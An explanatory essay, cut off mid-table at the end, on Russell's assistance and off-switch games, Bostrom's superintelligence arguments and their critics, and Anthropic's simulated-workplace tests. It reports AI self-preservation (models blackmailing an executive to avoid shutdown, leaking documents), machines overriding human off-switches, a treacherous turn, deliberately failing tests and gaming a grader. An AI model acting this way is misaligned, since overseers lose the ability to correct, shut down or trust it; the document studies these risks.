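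An ordinary reinforcement learning system could get the highest possible reward by manipulating the person who gives it. Under Russell's principles, a reward is only evidence of what that person wants, so tampering with it would leave the machine less well informed and no closer to its goal. A chatbot built this way would treat a thumbs-up as evidence that an answer had helped, and could give it less weight if users tend to reward flattery.

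Russell and his colleagues turned the principles into a mathematical model called an assistance game, originally named "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". A person and a machine receive the same payoff, but only the person knows the reward function that determines it. Knowing it here means being able to act on one's preferences, not necessarily to state them, just as people can hear the difference between "cat" and "cut" without being able to write down the rule.

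The machine starts with a probability for each reward function the person might have, and updates these probabilities during the game. Unlike in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the person knows the machine is there and can teach it, for example by showing it where the spare coffee is. The machine can also ask questions.

Uncertainty about the reward function makes no difference if the machine can't learn anything more about it. The machine might as well maximise the average of the possible reward functions, which is a fixed objective, as in the standard model. But when people can still reveal what they want, the machine may do better to wait and find out.

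### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues including Russell, applied this idea to the coffee robot's problem. In the game, a machine considering an action has three options. It can act at once, bypassing human oversight, switch itself off, or defer, which means proposing the action and letting a person either allow it or switch the machine off.

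*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) includes Russell's numerical example, in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0.

If Rob defers and Alice judges correctly, she will allow the booking whenever its value is positive. The probability of a positive value is 60 percent, and the average value in those cases is 30, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 points come from the bad bookings she prevents, which have a probability of 40 percent and an average value of −20.

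Rob gains from leaving the off-switch alone because Alice knows something Rob doesn't. If Rob were certain the booking was worth 10, deferring to Alice would be worth at most 10, and less if she might refuse by mistake.

Mistakes matter even when Rob is uncertain. Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer at rate e, whatever the stakes. She now allows good bookings only 1 − e of the time, which is worth 18(1 − e), and she allows bad ones at rate e, which costs 8e. Deferring is worth the difference:

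18(1 − e) − 8e = 18 − 26e

This is more than the 10 points from booking at once only when e is below 8/26, or about 0.31. If Alice is wrong more often than that, Rob does better by its own estimate if it books without asking.

### When people make mistakes

The allowable error rate of 31 percent shrinks quickly as the machine becomes more confident. Neth considers a version in which Rob puts the hotel's value between −10 and +90. The last row of the table is for an even more confident machine.

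| Rob's estimate of the booking's value | Booking at once | Deferring to someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to +60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
| −10 to +90 | 40 | 40.5 | 1.2% |
| −1 to +99 | 49 | 49.005 | 0.01% |

People easily exceed an error rate of 1.2 percent. Neth points out that they lie about their preferences, including to themselves, and that a machine can mishear them.

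The constant error rate is a harsh assumption, because people usually take more care when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which a mistake is less likely the more serious it would be. In one setting of the formula, Alice allows a booking worth −2 about 45 percent of the time, but a booking worth −20 only 12 percent of the time. In the original hotel example, she is then wrong in about 14 percent of cases, and deferring to her is worth about 16.5, compared with 14.4 if the same 14 percent error rate applied to every booking. But a confident enough machine will still override a person who is unreliable enough.

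Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think a machine should sometimes keep a person from switching it off. They describe a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off-switch. The car's task is clear, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

This reply is reasonable as long as the machine's confidence is justified. Neth objects that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying the right reward function, but if people can err, whether the machine defers depends on the probabilities it starts with, which are presumably just as hard to get right. He borrows an example from *Human Compatible*, a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. A machine that is confident people would approve might go ahead without asking. It might also ask, be told "no", decide that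 the answer was probably a mistake and go ahead anyway.

Neth identifies the main weakness of the off-switch result. People most need an off-switch when a machine is confident but wrong about what they want, which is also when, by its own reasoning, the machine has the least incentive to leave the switch working.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that too much uncertainty makes a machine less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

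### Other ways deference can fail

A machine may not defer to a person, even one with perfect judgement, if it has information that the person lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-wrote, gives the example of a machine with code for deleting some files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, but only the machine can see which version the code was written for. The table shows what running the code is worth in each of the four equally likely cases.

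| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, the user should say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the machine runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. Not asking is better for the user here because the older code can't do much damage. But a designer who wants the machine to ask every time can't rely on shared goals to make it do so. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less.

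The original game also lasts only one round, and asking the person has no downside. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) describes a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The machine proposes the first action, and the person tells it to shut down. The machine learns that the first action is bad, but the second might still be good, so it stays on and proposes that next. Adding a "wait" button solves this problem. The person can press it to hear another proposal, so an order to shut down then means that nothing else is worth trying.

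Freedman and Gleave don't have as neat a solution for the burden that asking places on people. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless, so a helpful one will sometimes act without asking. They add that the disobedient machines in their examples mostly pause or gather more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected.

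Another approach is to make deference a goal in its own right. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five goals in a strict order, with deference and keeping the off-switch available ranked above doing its task. Under this ranking, a machine that was confident about the hotel would have no reason to override Alice. But the designers would again be writing part of the objective by hand, and they would have to define deference correctly.

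### When the machine is wrong about people

A machine that learns people's preferences from their behaviour needs a model of how the two are related. Russell gives the example of a chess player who loses. A machine that assumed people always act rationally would infer that she wanted to lose.

As Gabriel noted, observation alone can't settle the matter. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* describes an earlier proof that nobody can deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behaviour without further assumptions. Russell has questioned whether this matters in practice. It would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov, who won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, was trying to lose and won by mistake. But we know this because we already know what chess champions want. A machine would need that knowledge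 too, and designers would need to worry about cases where the right assumption is less obvious.

The off-switch result can also fail if an assumption is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructed scenarios in which a programmer's error in the set of possible rewards removed the machine's incentive to obey a shutdown command. If the true reward function isn't among the possibilities the machine considers, more evidence can make it certain of the wrong one. Russell's second principle allows for a machine that never becomes completely certain, but the remaining uncertainty only helps if the machine still considers the true reward function possible.

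*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more basic objection. An assistance game assumes that a person has a utility function, which gives every outcome a value on a single scale, and that the machine only has to learn that function. If some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can rank them, there is no such function to learn. Someone torn between caring for a parent and taking a job abroad may not have a utility function that settles the choice. A machine could still learn a lot about this person, but it would be wrong to treat every hesitation as a sign that it needs more data.

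### Many people, and people who change

Russell's basic assistance game includes only one person. He accepts that real machines will affect many people with conflicting wishes, and he lists this as an open problem, along with how to treat evil preferences and the wish to have more than one's neighbours. Researchers have extended assistance games to several people, but these versions need a rule for weighing one person's preferences against another's. A defendant and a judge who disagree about COMPAS would probably disagree about that rule too.

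Russell tentatively suggests a test for evil preferences, based on Kant's ethics. If everyone had a reward function that placed no value on other people's well-being, nobody would get much reward, so a machine could treat such a function as inconsistent and set it aside. The test might exclude sadistic preferences, but it wouldn't settle disputes between decent people.

Preferences also change over time. Russell asks whether a machine in 2022 should serve the person as they are then, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. The machine might also change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which Russell worries about with social media feeds. The off-switch doesn't prevent this, because people whose preferences have changed may see no reason to press it.

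One of Russell's earlier suggestions was to have the machine maximise the person's original reward function, so that it would gain nothing by changing the person. But people also change for good reasons, such as education or experience, and the machine would then fail them by pursuing preferences they no longer hold. Russell doesn't claim to have solved this problem.

### Building houses in Minecraft

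For years, researchers had solved only tiny assistance games, with around ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, tried one with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft while an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block by either player earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

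An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain reward by stopping the person from building.

In their new algorithm, AssistanceZero, one part of a neural network predicts which block the person wants in each place, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program uses both predictions to plan its moves. The researchers trained it with a simulated builder based on recordings of five people, then compared it with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, a method similar to an early stage of chatbot training.

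| Assistant | Actions taken by the simulated builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained by imitation | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained with an assistance game | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. The AssistanceZero assistant also learned from corrections. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

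This is good evidence that assistance games can work beyond toy problems, but it doesn't address the hardest objections. The players had a blueprint, so they knew exactly what they wanted, and it didn't change. The assistant had to satisfy only one person, and the experiment didn't test whether it would accept being switched off.

### Do language models fit the argument?

In 2022, Russell described language models as brittle and often parrot-like. He expected AI to move back towards modular systems built on logic and probability theory. So far the leading developers have stayed with large neural networks. This matters for his proposal because a language model, unlike a system that reasons with explicit probabilities, has no obvious place to represent its uncertainty about what people want.

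The standard model doesn't describe a language model well if the model has only learned to predict text. Its training objective is to imitate what people write, which doesn't favour any particular state of the world. Later stages of training, which use rewards, fit Russell's description better. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that training on human ratings doesn't encourage a model to stay uncertain about what the user wants. People rate one answer at a time, so a clarifying question tends to score lower than a confident guess.

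Russell writes that the dangerous objectives will be ones that people have put into machines. This leaves out goal misgeneralisation, the failure in CoinRun, which makes the problem look worse because even a perfect objective wouldn't be enough. It could also affect his solution, since a neural network trained to play assistance games might learn something that looks like helpfulness only in the games it was trained on.

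Language models weaken the King Midas argument in one respect, because they are trained on a great deal of text about what people value. A modern chatbot could easily explain what is wrong with Midas's wish. *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* proposes using this knowledge to supply the assumptions that behaviour alone can't. One reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggests that optimists would go further and argue that a model which starts by imitating people might keep human-like goals through later training. But a model can describe what people want without acting on it, and GPT-4o could presumably have explained why flattery is bad advice while it was flattering people.

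It is also unclear whether language models choose actions in the way Russell's arguments assume. Neth notes that nothing in their architecture obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. If they don't maximise it, that weakens both the argument that a machine would protect its off-switch and the proof that an uncertain machine would leave the switch alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to train language models with assistance games, though they haven't tested it. One model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would have to work out the task through conversation, and a third model would judge whether the assistant had succeeded. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and little to gain from appearing to succeed. But the judge's verdict would still be a proxy, and an assistant might learn to exploit the judge's errors.

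Russell has become more critical of the word "alignment". The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* reports his reaction after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra because tests showed it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned: "I think it's about time." According to InternetUA's account of the same interview, he regrets introducing the term in 2014, because people take it to mean building machines that know exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable. He wants governments to certify AI models before release, as they do passenger aircraft, which would mean deciding how much risk is acceptable.

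## Nick Bostrom's argument about highly capable systems

Russell wants governments to certify AI models before release, which works only if tests can show how a model will behave afterwards. Nick Bostrom has argued that tests may not show this if the machine is far more capable than people. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) set out the two claims that support his argument, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed them into a warning about catastrophe.

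1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently. A final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom calls this claim the orthogonality thesis.
2. Most final goals give a capable system reasons to seek the same instrumental goals, including survival, resources and keeping its final goal unchanged. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
3. The first system far more capable than people might gain a decisive lead, large enough to act on those reasons whatever anyone else did.
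4. Therefore, if that system had the wrong final goal, the result could be catastrophic and irreversible.

This conclusion is only about what could happen. Bostrom goes further in the book and calls catastrophe a plausible default outcome. That depends on another claim, that the first such system will probably have a wrong goal unless people make a special effort to prevent this. His reason is that a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi would be much easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare.

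### What almost any goal makes useful

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. A machine could use this skill to cure a disease or to count the grains of sand on a beach. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It doesn't imply that designers could easily give a machine whichever goal they chose.

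The second premise lets us predict something about a machine without knowing its final goal. Like Russell's coffee robot, a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. It also has a reason to stop people from changing that goal. If a machine that calculates pi came to prefer poetry, it would produce fewer digits, so its current goal gives it a reason to prevent the change. Better reasoning, better technology and more resources would also help a machine achieve almost any goal.

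Bostrom qualifies this argument in several ways. A program that can copy itself may have no reason to protect any particular copy, as long as something with the same goal keeps running. A machine might change its own goal to win trust, for example by coming to value keeping its promises so that others will make deals with it. Rivals of similar power could also make expansion too difficult to be worthwhile. The case for unlimited expansion is strongest for a machine that has no serious rivals and has technology that makes extra resources easy to obtain.

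### Smiles and paperclips

Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for a machine satisfying its stated goal in a way that violates its designers' intentions. If the goal is to make people smile, a powerful machine might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins. If the designers forbade the machine from interfering with those muscles, it might stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they changed the goal to making people happy, the machine might implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres.

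Each new rule blocks one plan, and the machine then looks for the next best way to reach the same goal. The designers have to foresee all these plans, but the machine is better at finding them. Bostrom therefore thinks people should still worry about a goal even if they can find no flaw in it.

In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth, and then larger and larger parts of the universe, into paperclips. The problem seems to be that the goal has no limit, so the designers might ask for at least one million paperclips instead.

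Bostrom argues that giving a machine a limited goal, such as making at least one million paperclips, might not help, because the machine can never assign a probability of 100 percent to having succeeded. Suppose success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and the machine assigns a 99.9 percent probability to having made a million. If a recount would raise that probability to 99.99 percent by letting the machine correct any shortfall, recounting adds 0.0009 in expected value and stopping adds nothing. The machine therefore recounts, then perhaps builds more computers to check its counting. Changing the goal to exactly one million, or to any number between 999,000 and 1,001,000, doesn't solve the problem. Bostrom calls this failure "infrastructure profusion" because the damage comes from what the machine builds in pursuit of its goal.

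Another option is a machine that accepts the first plan it finds that has at least a 95 percent chance of success. It might build one ordinary factory and stop, but the first plan it finds isn't guaranteed to be modest.

The recounting argument assumes that further checks don't reduce the machine's own measure of success. If each recount reduced that measure by 0.001, the machine in the example would stop immediately. Bostrom doesn't claim that the problem is unsolvable, and he accepts that penalties for large effects on the world might help. Designers would still have to define a large effect correctly.

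### Good behaviour while weak

Bostrom argues that good behaviour in a closed environment doesn't show that a new machine is safe to release. A machine with a harmful goal would also have a reason to behave well, since people would otherwise change it or switch it off. It might fail some tests of its abilities on purpose to avoid alarming anyone. Once it was too strong to stop, it would no longer have a reason to cooperate. Bostrom calls this change of behaviour the "treacherous turn".

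Passing a test is evidence that a machine is harmless only if a harmful machine would be more likely to fail. Suppose developers think there is a 50 percent chance that a machine has a harmful goal. If a harmful machine would pass every test as reliably as a harmless one, the chance is still 50 percent after 100 passes. If a harmful machine would fail 1 percent of tests and a harmless one would fail none, 100 passes reduce the chance to about 27 percent. Harmful machines that plan better should make fewer mistakes that reveal their goals, so passing tests should be weaker evidence that a capable machine is harmless.

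A treacherous turn can happen without deception. Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to put electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The machine wasn't hiding anything when it behaved well, but its good behaviour was still a poor predictor of what it would do later. The coin program failed similarly when the coin moved, but here the machine's own abilities change the situation.

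Experience with weaker systems could add to the false confidence. Bostrom imagines driverless cars having fewer accidents as they get smarter over the years, which leads people to conclude that smarter machines are safer.

The version of this argument that involves deception is most convincing if machines pass quickly from being too weak to deceive people to being too strong to stop. If progress is gradual, some machines will probably try to deceive people and fail, which would warn developers. Bostrom suggests traps to produce such warnings, such as a fake internet connection that shuts the machine down if it tries to connect. Researchers have since given language models comparable temptations in simulated workplaces. As Bostrom points out, a trap does little good if the developers make a superficial change and switch the machine back on.

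### Ways of giving a machine values

Bostrom regards confinement as a temporary measure at best, so a machine eventually needs the right goals. The timing is difficult because an early machine may be unable to represent something as complex as human welfare, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its goal. He considers several ways to solve this "value-loading problem".

| Method | How it would work | Main difficulty |
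|---|---|---|
| Direct coding | Programmers write out what the machine should value | Words like "happiness" must be reduced to operations a computer can perform |
| Evolution | A search generates many designs and keeps those that pass a test | The winners may meet the test without sharing its purpose, and the search might create minds that suffer |
| Reinforcement learning | The machine receives rewards for good behaviour | A capable machine may take control of the reward |
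| Value accretion | The machine acquires values from experience, as children do | The human process is hard to copy, and the machine may disable its version |
| Scaffolding | Programmers start with simple goals and replace them later | The machine may resist the replacement |
| Value learning | The machine has a fixed goal of satisfying values it must discover | Programmers must define what counts as evidence about those values |

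Bostrom also considers starting with a digital copy of a human brain, which would already have human values, or building a system from many agents that check one another. In the second case, a few agents would receive each upgrade first, and the others would examine those agents before accepting the upgrade.

Bostrom finds value learning promising. He illustrates it with a machine whose goal is to carry out whatever values someone has written on a note in a sealed envelope. The machine rates each action y by a formula, given here in slightly simplified notation:

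Value of y = Σ P(w | E, y) × Σ P(U | w) × U(w)

The first sum is over the possible states of the world, w, each weighted by its probability given the evidence E and the action. The second is over the possible sets of values, U, each weighted by the probability that it is the one on the note.

Suppose the machine thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the goal written in the note is to make paperclips and a 10 percent chance that it is to promote human welfare. Covering the planet with paperclip factories is worth 1 in the first case and −100 in the second, so doing it immediately has an expected value of 0.9 − 10 = −9.1. Opening the envelope first, then doing something worth 1 by whichever goal it contains, has an expected value of 1. The machine therefore has a strong reason to read the note before it does anything drastic.

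This is close to Russell's assistance game, and it also depends on designers defining the goal correctly. If the goal refers to whatever the note contains, the machine can replace the note with one that is easier to satisfy. Human values aren't written on a note, so a machine would have to infer them from evidence such as people's behaviour or brains.

Somebody would also have to choose which values to give the machine. Since people have often been wrong about morality, Bostrom favours "indirect normativity", which means specifying a process for finding the right values instead of listing them. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that a machine should carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The machine would act only where these improved wishes broadly agreed.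 For instance, people have different favourite dishes but agree that food shouldn't be poisonous. The proposal leaves open whose wishes count, including whether those of future people and animals do.

A machine could instead aim to do what is morally right and use its intelligence to work out what that is. Bostrom worries that if the right action is always the one that produces the most pleasure, the machine might replace people with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. He therefore considers a machine that follows humanity's extrapolated wishes within moral limits. A simpler instruction is "Do What I Mean". Bostrom thinks that if programmers knew how to code this in a general and powerful way, they would need no other goal.

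### Would a wise machine abandon a bad goal?

Some philosophers reject the first premise because they believe in objective moral truths that motivate anyone who fully understands them. On their view, a machine much wiser than people would understand that making paperclips isn't worth destroying the Earth, and it would stop.

Derek Parfit imagined a man with "Future-Tuesday-Indifference", who cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Bostrom replies that the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all that intelligence means in the thesis. Similarly, a machine could plan very well while lacking whatever ability makes moral truths motivating.

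This reply is enough to defend the thesis as Bostrom states it. To refute the thesis, a moral realist would have to show that great skill at planning is impossible without moral motivation. But the thesis leaves open how often planning skill and moral motivation will occur together in practice. A language model learns about planning and morality from much of the same text, so its abilities and values may not be independent, even if some other machine's could be.

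### From useful goals to seizing power

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a different objection to the second premise in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will therefore seek power, and that they will seek so much that humanity permanently loses control. Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and the third must be true for the catastrophe to occur.

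Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A machine with several goals might hold back for the same reason. Not every misalignment would lead to disaster, either. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't overthrow humanity to sell more tea. It would do that only if it cared far too little about the harm, or far too much about something else.

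Bostrom's paperclip machine has only one goal, so it has no scruples to weigh against achieving it. He also warns against relying on a machine that cooperates only because cooperating is useful to it, since its behaviour could change as soon as its circumstances did. Both men could therefore agree about how the paperclip machine would behave, but they disagree about how likely people are to build something like it.

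Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the second premise a mathematical basis in 2021. Their result, which Thorstad analyses, is about machines that choose the best action for a given set of rewards. In a simplified version, a machine can reach nine different final outcomes if it stays on and only one if it shuts down. If all ten have different values and every ranking of them is equally likely, shutdown comes top in only 10 percent of cases, and in the other 90 percent the machine does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured from such results that the best strategies for most goals tend to involve accumulating resources at other agents' expense.

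Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with many harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. With 81 of these states and the original nine outcomes, a harmless state ranks highest in 81 of 90 cases, so counting outcomes suggests that 90 percent of machines would choose to count sheep for ever. If that is right, designers could make machines safe by offering them a Dreamland. But a sophisticated machine might see the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case counting outcomes is a poor way to predict whether it would accept being shut down.

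Thorstad adds that a machine acts on the goals it has, and counting all the goals it might have had is little help in working out what those are. To show that most real machines would resist shutdown, one would have to know which goals training tends to produce.

Even a preference for keeping options open needn't lead to a takeover. Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad cites, also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to have this preference. But he points out that disempowering people could close off some of a machine's options, for example by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

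These objections don't refute the modest version of the second premise, which is that a machine with a goal that extends into the future will usually achieve less of it if someone switches it off. But the objections show that predicting a catastrophe also requires some evidence about the machine's other goals.

### Getting far enough ahead

Bostrom's third premise requires a machine to become much more capable than both people and other machines. He describes its rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Once the machine provides most of that effort itself, each improvement helps produce the next.

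In one of Bostrom's models, human effort doubles a machine's ability every 18 months, and improvement becomes easier as the machine gets better. Once the machine contributes as much as people do, its ability doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. If the difficulty of improvement stayed constant, growth would be exponential but slower. Bostrom offers these as illustrations and accepts that physical limits would eventually slow any such growth.

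The speed of this growth matters because rivals are rarely far behind. Bostrom looked at six twentieth-century technologies, including the atomic bomb and satellite launches, and found that the leading country was roughly one month to five years ahead of the next. But even a short lead could be enough. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the point where its machine does most of the work, then three more to reach strong superintelligence. With a six-month head start, it would finish three months before its rival reached even the first point.

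If the process takes years or decades, Bostrom expects several projects to develop advanced machines at the same time. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, thinks that unaligned AIs would then work within society instead of overthrowing it, by campaigning for legal rights, getting jobs and trading their labour for property. On this view, people could gain from the trade, and a machine with goals that nobody intended could still be good for them on balance.

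Bostrom replies that laws and markets can restrain a powerful agent only while others are strong enough to enforce them. Several machines might also agree to rule together, which could leave people no better off than if one machine had taken control. Trade would protect people only as long as the machines gained more from cooperating than from taking what they wanted.

A decisive lead would also make the harm irreversible. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a more recent book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares with a similar argument, Adler contrasts AI with space travel. A failed landing may cost hundreds of millions of dollars and set engineers back several years, but they can try again. No one would be left to try again if a superintelligent machine killed everyone, as the book warns. If no machine had such power, people might be able to recover even from a serious mistake.

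### Understanding values and acting on them

Many early warnings about AI involved machines that took instructions too literally. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to get out of a building, and a genie throws her out instead of carrying her to safety. A modern language model could easily identify the problem with this outcome or with Midas's wish.

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this should change people's minds. He directed his argument at Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long warned about advanced AI. They usually answered that a machine would of course understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them.

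Barnett agreed that they had never expected machines to lack understanding. But he thought this answer skipped a step. People need a way to specify human values, such as a function that reliably distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones, before they can make a machine pursue those values. An AI that understood human values might not provide this, because it could lie or stay silent. Barnett pointed out that MIRI's researchers had also called this step difficult. In 2016, for example, Soares wrote that safely extracting people's preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

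GPT-4 seemed to have made the step much easier. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what users meant. Barnett expected that people could soon ask such a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an average person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that making a machine care was easy.

Bostrom's 2014 argument supports part of each side's case. He imagined a reader objecting that a superintelligent machine would know that people who asked for happiness didn't want electrodes in their brains. He answered that "the AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant", but its goal would be to make people happy, not to do what its programmers had meant. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide from the same year, summarises his answer the same way. The disaster he described therefore did not depend on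 the machine misunderstanding people.

But Bostrom also wrote that programmers should ideally give a machine the right motivation before it could fully understand human concepts or intentions. He worried that by the time a machine had this understanding, it might be powerful enough to resist correction. Language models, however, could follow everyday instructions well while developers could still easily retrain them. *Varieties of Doom*, a later LessWrong post, makes this point against Bostrom, arguing that AIs will probably understand the goals people give them before they become superintelligent. Bostrom's remark about electrodes concerns a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't answer this objection. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect such good language abilities so early.

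This early understanding lets developers describe what they want in ordinary language and train a model to act on the description, which Bostrom thought they might not be able to do. This is at least a rough version of "Do What I Mean". The early understanding also weakens his claim that a machine with a simple, inhuman goal would be much easier to build. For a company that starts with a model trained on human writing, a helpful assistant may well be easier to build than a machine whose only goal is to calculate pi.

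A year after his original post, Barnett restated his argument with more emphasis on behaviour. He wrote that language models understand instructions and usually carry them out as the user intended, so the old picture of a machine pursuing a flawed goal to its logical extreme poorly fits current models.

The critics' reply is still strong for more capable systems. A model that rates outcomes as well as an average person would will make some mistakes, and a powerful machine trained to maximise those ratings could find and exploit them, as chatbots exploit errors in reward models. Good behaviour in ordinary use is also weak evidence of how a system will behave when doing what people want conflicts with what training has rewarded.

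By 2026 the dispute had shifted to how far language models' moral understanding protects against bad goals. Thorstad tested Russell's example of a superintelligent machine that gives everyone tumours because this is the fastest way to cure cancer. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It replied that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, not to cause needless harm. Thorstad takes this to illustrate why capable models are less likely to exploit a badly stated goal.

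The answer is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the problem, but much weaker evidence of what a model would do if it had been trained to cure cancer, could run its own experiments and earned more reward for faster results. The OpenAI model that returned 4 could presumably identify an odd number, but it still chose the answer it predicted the grader would reward.

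## Experiments in simulated workplaces

Bostrom's argument implies that an AI system with almost any goal has a reason to resist replacement. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study that tested whether 16 leading models would act on that reason. In its best-known scenario, a model has access to a fictional company's emails, which show that the model will be shut down at 5 p.m. and that the executive responsible, Kyle Johnson, is having an affair. In one run, Claude threatened to tell Johnson's wife and the board about the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

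VentureBeat reports how often five of the models resorted to blackmail.

| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers varied the scenario to see what triggered the misconduct. Either a threat of replacement or a conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's new direction was enough by itself. When there was a conflict but no threat, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time.

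Some models also blackmailed the executive when the replacement was a better model with the same goal. This fits Bostrom's account poorly, because a machine that pursued only its goal should have accepted a more capable successor. However, some models' written reasoning expressed distrust of the successor's intentions.

Adding instructions not to endanger people or use personal affairs as leverage reduced the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. The researchers also asked Claude to judge whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1 percent of the runs where it judged the situation real and in 6.5 percent of those where it judged it a test. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways.

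*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate when their goals* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the researchers acknowledged forcing models into "binary choices between failure and harm". Real jobs usually offer other options, such as raising an objection. The researchers had not seen this kind of misconduct outside experiments.

### Why Claude blackmailed, and what reduced it

Anthropic later traced the behaviour mostly to a gap in its safety training, which for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that in an unfamiliar job with tools, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in its training text, including science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

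Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced its average rate of misconduct on three tests only from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also included the AI's ethical reasons reduced it to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked about as well.

The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing people in Anthropic's tests. However, Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. In very different situations, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training.

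A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate from 0 to about 7 percent. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison because the researchers changed the model's awareness of being tested themselves.

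### Newer models in new scenarios

Lynch and colleagues also searched for new situations in which 2026 models misbehave. They then ran each of these three scenarios 20 times per model.

| Scenario | Misconduct counted | Highest rate | Models with none |
|---|---|---|---|
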